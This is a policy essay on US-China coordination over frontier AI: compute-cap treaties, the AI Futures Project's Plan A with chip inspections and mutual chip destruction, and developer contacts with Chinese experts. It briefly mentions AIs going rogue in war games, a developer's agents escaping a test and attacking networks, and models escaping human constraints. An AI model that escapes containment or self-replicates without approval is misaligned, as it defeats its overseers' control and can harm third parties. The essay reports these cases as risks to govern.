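MIRI's draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have forbidden both. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Companies could still sell their existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving car software.

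Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblower tips to look for existing chips.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on compute. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ after t years. The figure reaches 10²² when 3ᵗ = 100, so

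t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

In a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could match one at the treaty's upper limit today. The MIRI researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. They consider that few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Many of those people work for frontier developers, whose main research programmes would become illegal.

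MIRI's best argument against waiting is that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which is much more intrusive than controlling training alone. This is a problem for both other views, because Anthropic wants American developers to keep advancing and Marsh's small first deal would let training continue.

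The MIRI researchers admit the obvious objection that neither government is willing to stop. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so their first steps are similar to Marsh's.

They disagree more about how long a halt could last. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He expects a long pause in AI to collapse too, or to give a secret project time to catch up. The MIRI researchers accept that their treaty might fail, but they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than a short one that turns out not to be enough.

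### Does a country that is ahead have a reason to bargain?

A large American lead would give China more reason to want a deal and the United States less. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and once worked at OpenAI, discussed this in a July 2026 podcast, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He did not hold a strong view but guessed that the United States was less likely to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are fine.

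The leading country has a reason to bargain if it fears its own AI. Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to explode by accident and are of little use in domestic politics. An AI might turn on the country that built it, or help a president or chief executive seize power. A president who believed this would want a slowdown even with a two-year lead, but would otherwise see only the drawbacks. The size of the lead may therefore matter less than whether officials believe the warnings, which developers can influence by showing them evidence.

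Anthropic's approach also leaves very little time. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it expects transformative AI by the same year. If both happen, serious talks would start when the technology was already at its most dangerous. Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, so someone would need to start building it well before then.

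The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies during an AI crisis. Kokotajlo said that the players representing the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown in several of them, but usually after an AI had gone rogue. Role-play is weak evidence of how real governments would act, but this result fits the worry that leaders will want an agreement only when it is too late to design one.

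This is an argument against requiring a lead over China before talks, but not against having one. The United States could build inspection tools and tighten export controls at the same time. Amodei takes much the same position in his November essay.

China's interest in a deal is also uncertain. In July, Kokotajlo thought Chinese leaders probably did not take loss of control seriously and believed time was on their side. A blogger's critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts they will change their minds soon. China is behind in AI models but ahead in many other areas, including batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. The critic finds it hard to imagine such a confident country accepting one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect.

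One of the scenario's authors replied that if China catches up, there is much less reason to think it would want a deal, but the United States would then have more reason to want one. If each country wants an agreement mainly when it is losing, the best time to negotiate is while neither can be sure of winning.

### What would *AI 2040* ask of companies?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, is the most detailed version of a US-China deal. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 writes that all new training would stop temporarily while governments negotiated. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would then resume training and selling models. Both countries would cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap at the same rate.

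Developers would have to publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. A public website would show real-time logs of activity in their research data centres. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo summed this up as openness about "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations with the models would not be published.

This openness would let outside scientists, rival companies and foreign regulators notice a dangerous experiment while it was running, whereas monthly inspections would give a company weeks between visits to do something forbidden. But the United States would keep its advantage in compute while giving up its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. An American developer would lose most of its trade secrets and have to compete mainly on its products, its chips and the quality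 of its trained models.

Each country would also declare its AI chips and let the other inspect them. Alexander reports an estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and investigators could trace many of the rest through sales records. The chips would go to licensed sites with monitoring equipment. By the proposal's estimate, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

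A country could still hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and train a secret model. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Some people fear that a hidden cluster could do it in two years. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, the open projects could do it in a few months because they have far more compute. That is a good answer to anyone who sees hidden chips as a reason to keep racing, but it does not show that the estimate of more than a decade is right.

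Because both countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, a breakdown could be more dangerous than the original race. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence when it signs in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the country's extra chips might let it finish in a month. Plan A therefore gives each side two ways to destroy the chips that the other has installed since signing:

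- The new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country.
- The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. In a crisis, each side could seize the other's sites without attacking its territory, and the owners would probably wreck the chips before losing them.

The paper calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. A developer's newest data centres would run only as long as a foreign government allowed, so the developer would need to persuade its investors to accept that risk.

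80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it being adopted at 5% to 20%, slightly above Hamamoto's 3% to 15%. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it. These numbers are personal judgements and can change quickly. Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's introduction to its interview with him.

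### Who decides when the two countries disagree?

The same blogger mainly objects that *AI 2040* explains how governments would see and destroy each other's compute but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

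International agreements usually exist to replace this kind of confrontation with rules. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country does not automatically win. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and doubts that either country would sign. China would probably reject any voting rule that suited the United States, and giving other countries the deciding vote might satisfy neither.

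In the reply quoted earlier, the author said that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system, but that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the current race even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that the missing rules were an obstacle to adoption, because a leader would have to accept a definite new danger, a rival's power to cripple the economy, in exchange for protection from an uncertain one.

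The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, but experts might disagree for months about whether a training method was dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI could gain by destroying everyone's chips. And the threat might not be credible, because a country that carried it out would expect to lose its own new data centres too. Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down if they thought a risky project would probably turn out fine. He still prefers this arrangement to a race in which they would have less warning and less time to examine the evidence.

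Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the inspections need more trust than the plan accounts for. Each side would have to trust the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or behind schedule.

These criticisms are strongest against the full deal. The small agreement Marsh proposes would not let either country destroy the other's economy, so it could work without an elaborate court. It would also let both governments test the inspection equipment before anything important depended on it.

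### What have developers tried?

AI companies' best-known contacts with Chinese experts are the meetings that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere attended in Geneva in July and October 2023. According to the *Financial Times*, the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, arranged the meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them. The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy ideas. The companies' big Chinese competitors ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The organisers planned more rounds, but very little is public about what came of them.

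Scientists have been more open about their talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They met in England in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing they agreed on a statement of "red lines" that no AI should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Peng Zhang of Zhipu AI signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Zhipu still has no public safety framework, so it has no published plan for respecting the red lines.

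American developers took a larger part in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, a list of research priorities from a conference there the month before. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended, along with researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The document divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that rivals could share out of self-interest, much as competing aircraft makers all benefit from fewer crashes. It does not commit any company to do the research.

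The leading American developers have mostly stayed away from China's flagship event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Wired* reported that xAI was the only major American AI lab to send staff to the conference's forum in July 2025. With most of the companies absent, the American side of the conversation depended on people who no longer ran or worked for them. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

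Joint research has been mainly academic. For instance, in 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao and other scientists from several countries published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, but its work covers computing in general. An American and a Chinese frontier developer could test the same safety technique on their own models and compare results without exchanging weights, but no pair is publicly known to have done so.

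### What do the limits on Chinese customers mean for cooperation?

Over the same period, the developers restricted sales to China. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking software developers in mainland China from its services. In September 2025, Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies from using its services, and one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that the cost to the company would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

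A developer can refuse to sell its models in China and still discuss safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic fears that Chinese companies would use its models for military work or distil them, and discussing test methods at a conference allows neither. But the bans limit what Chinese experts can learn. American officials can download Chinese models and test them as closely as they like, while a Chinese institute cannot openly get access to even the ordinary version of Anthropic's best model. Chinese officials therefore have to take American safety claims largely on trust.

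A developer could narrow this gap without selling anything to China. It could let a neutral institute, perhaps in Singapore or Switzerland, run tests that Chinese experts helped design, and then publish the results. The developer would probably need the US government's consent for an unreleased model, so starting with a model already on sale would be easier.

### Where do the governments stand?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and discussed AI each time.

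| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due by November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Before the Beijing meeting, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that AI belonged on the agenda because Chinese models would soon match the hacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It acknowledged that former US officials, among others, were sceptical about official talks. The US and Chinese governments had met in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement. Salát points out in *Much Ado About Nothing* that the Beijing visit also produced no joint statement or signed agreements. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a planned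 dialogue on AI between the two governments a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

More detail emerged in September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same forum and channel but calls the subject artificial intelligence. Berkowitz also notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side must tell the other.

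Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries would also exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But human involvement can mean anything from choosing a target to approving a computer's list of targets, and the public accounts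 describe no way to check it.

Trump's other statements that autumn were mixed. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He seems willing to exchange information and manage crises, but has shown little interest in limiting what American companies build.

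Chinese officials sound more worried about AI risk than they used to. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is some evidence against Kokotajlo's July view that Chinese leaders do not take loss of control seriously. But it is not government policy, and Beijing could also use such warnings to argue that the leading country should slow down.

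China also wants a larger role in making the rules for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China has offered Shanghai as its headquarters and presents the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries. The US government rejects global governance of AI, so an American developer that joined a Chinese-led body would be opposing its home government. An American developer could contribute much more easily to the bilateral dialogue.

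### What can a company do with this?

A developer can help with the details the presidents left out. The incident channel is the best place to start, because developers usually learn of an AI accident before any government does. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack, but enter a Shanghai hospital's network instead. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might think the US government had ordered it.

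The developer would know that the incident was an accident, and could tell US officials when it began, which addresses the agents used and how to block them. Officials could pass this to Beijing within hours if they had agreed beforehand on what to report. The developer would not have to speak to the Chinese government. It could prepare by drafting a scale for rating incidents with CAISI, naming staff who can be reached at any hour, and running a drill.

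Companies could also work on verification. Kokotajlo wants them to set up divisions to develop monitoring devices, equipment that lets a data centre run models but not train them, and audits that protect customers' privacy. Developers know their own data centres better than any ministry does, and could test the equipment there. Even without an agreement, some of it would help protect model weights and show American regulators that a company was keeping its promises.

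Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods gives developers a third opportunity, since they and the testing institutes wrote most of those methods. A company could prepare versions that US officials are free to share, leaving out techniques that would help someone misuse a model.

Some of the work, such as the domestic regulation the AI Futures Project would now start with, does not need China's cooperation. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests requiring developers to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and 20% on research and training. He thinks about half now goes to research and training, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by a quarter to a half. A developer that supported such a rule would give Chinese officials better evidence of its sincerity than another joint statement would, because it would be accepting a limit on its own research.

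### Do company contacts do more harm than good?

Critics of safety coordination with China worry that it leaks technology. Even a conversation about safety can help a competitor, since the methods that reveal a model's hidden abilities can also show how to improve it. The risk depends on the topic, and a 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found verification methods and shared testing protocols comparatively suitable for cooperation. A developer can limit discussions to those topics and have its security staff review what it presents.

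Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated every American AI company. If he is right, China would learn very little from a seminar in Geneva, but the companies would also have reason to improve their security. He also recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated closely in the Second World War while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. That alliance did not need trust, but both sides recognised a common enemy, and the American and Chinese governments do not yet see AI that way.

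Another worry is that governments and companies could use the talks to improve their image. Beijing could point to prominent foreign guests as proof that the world accepts its approach to AI, which includes censorship and surveillance. A company could cite its dialogue with China to look responsible while still racing to develop AI. Private working meetings provide less publicity than a speech in Shanghai, but outsiders cannot judge meetings they don't know about. The scientists' dialogues handle this fairly well because participants meet in private and then publish a signed statement. Companies could do the same and also report what they changed as a result.

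Contacts can also conflict with official policy. An American company that discussed limits on chips or on the pace of development with Chinese officials would be negotiating over matters that are its government's to decide, and might mislead them about what Washington would accept. The Geneva organisers reduced this danger by keeping officials informed. In 2026 the risk is smaller for talks about testing and incidents, because the two governments have put those subjects on their agenda. Before meeting Chinese experts on these topics, a developer can inform the US officials who run the dialogue, and it can give them a written account afterwards.
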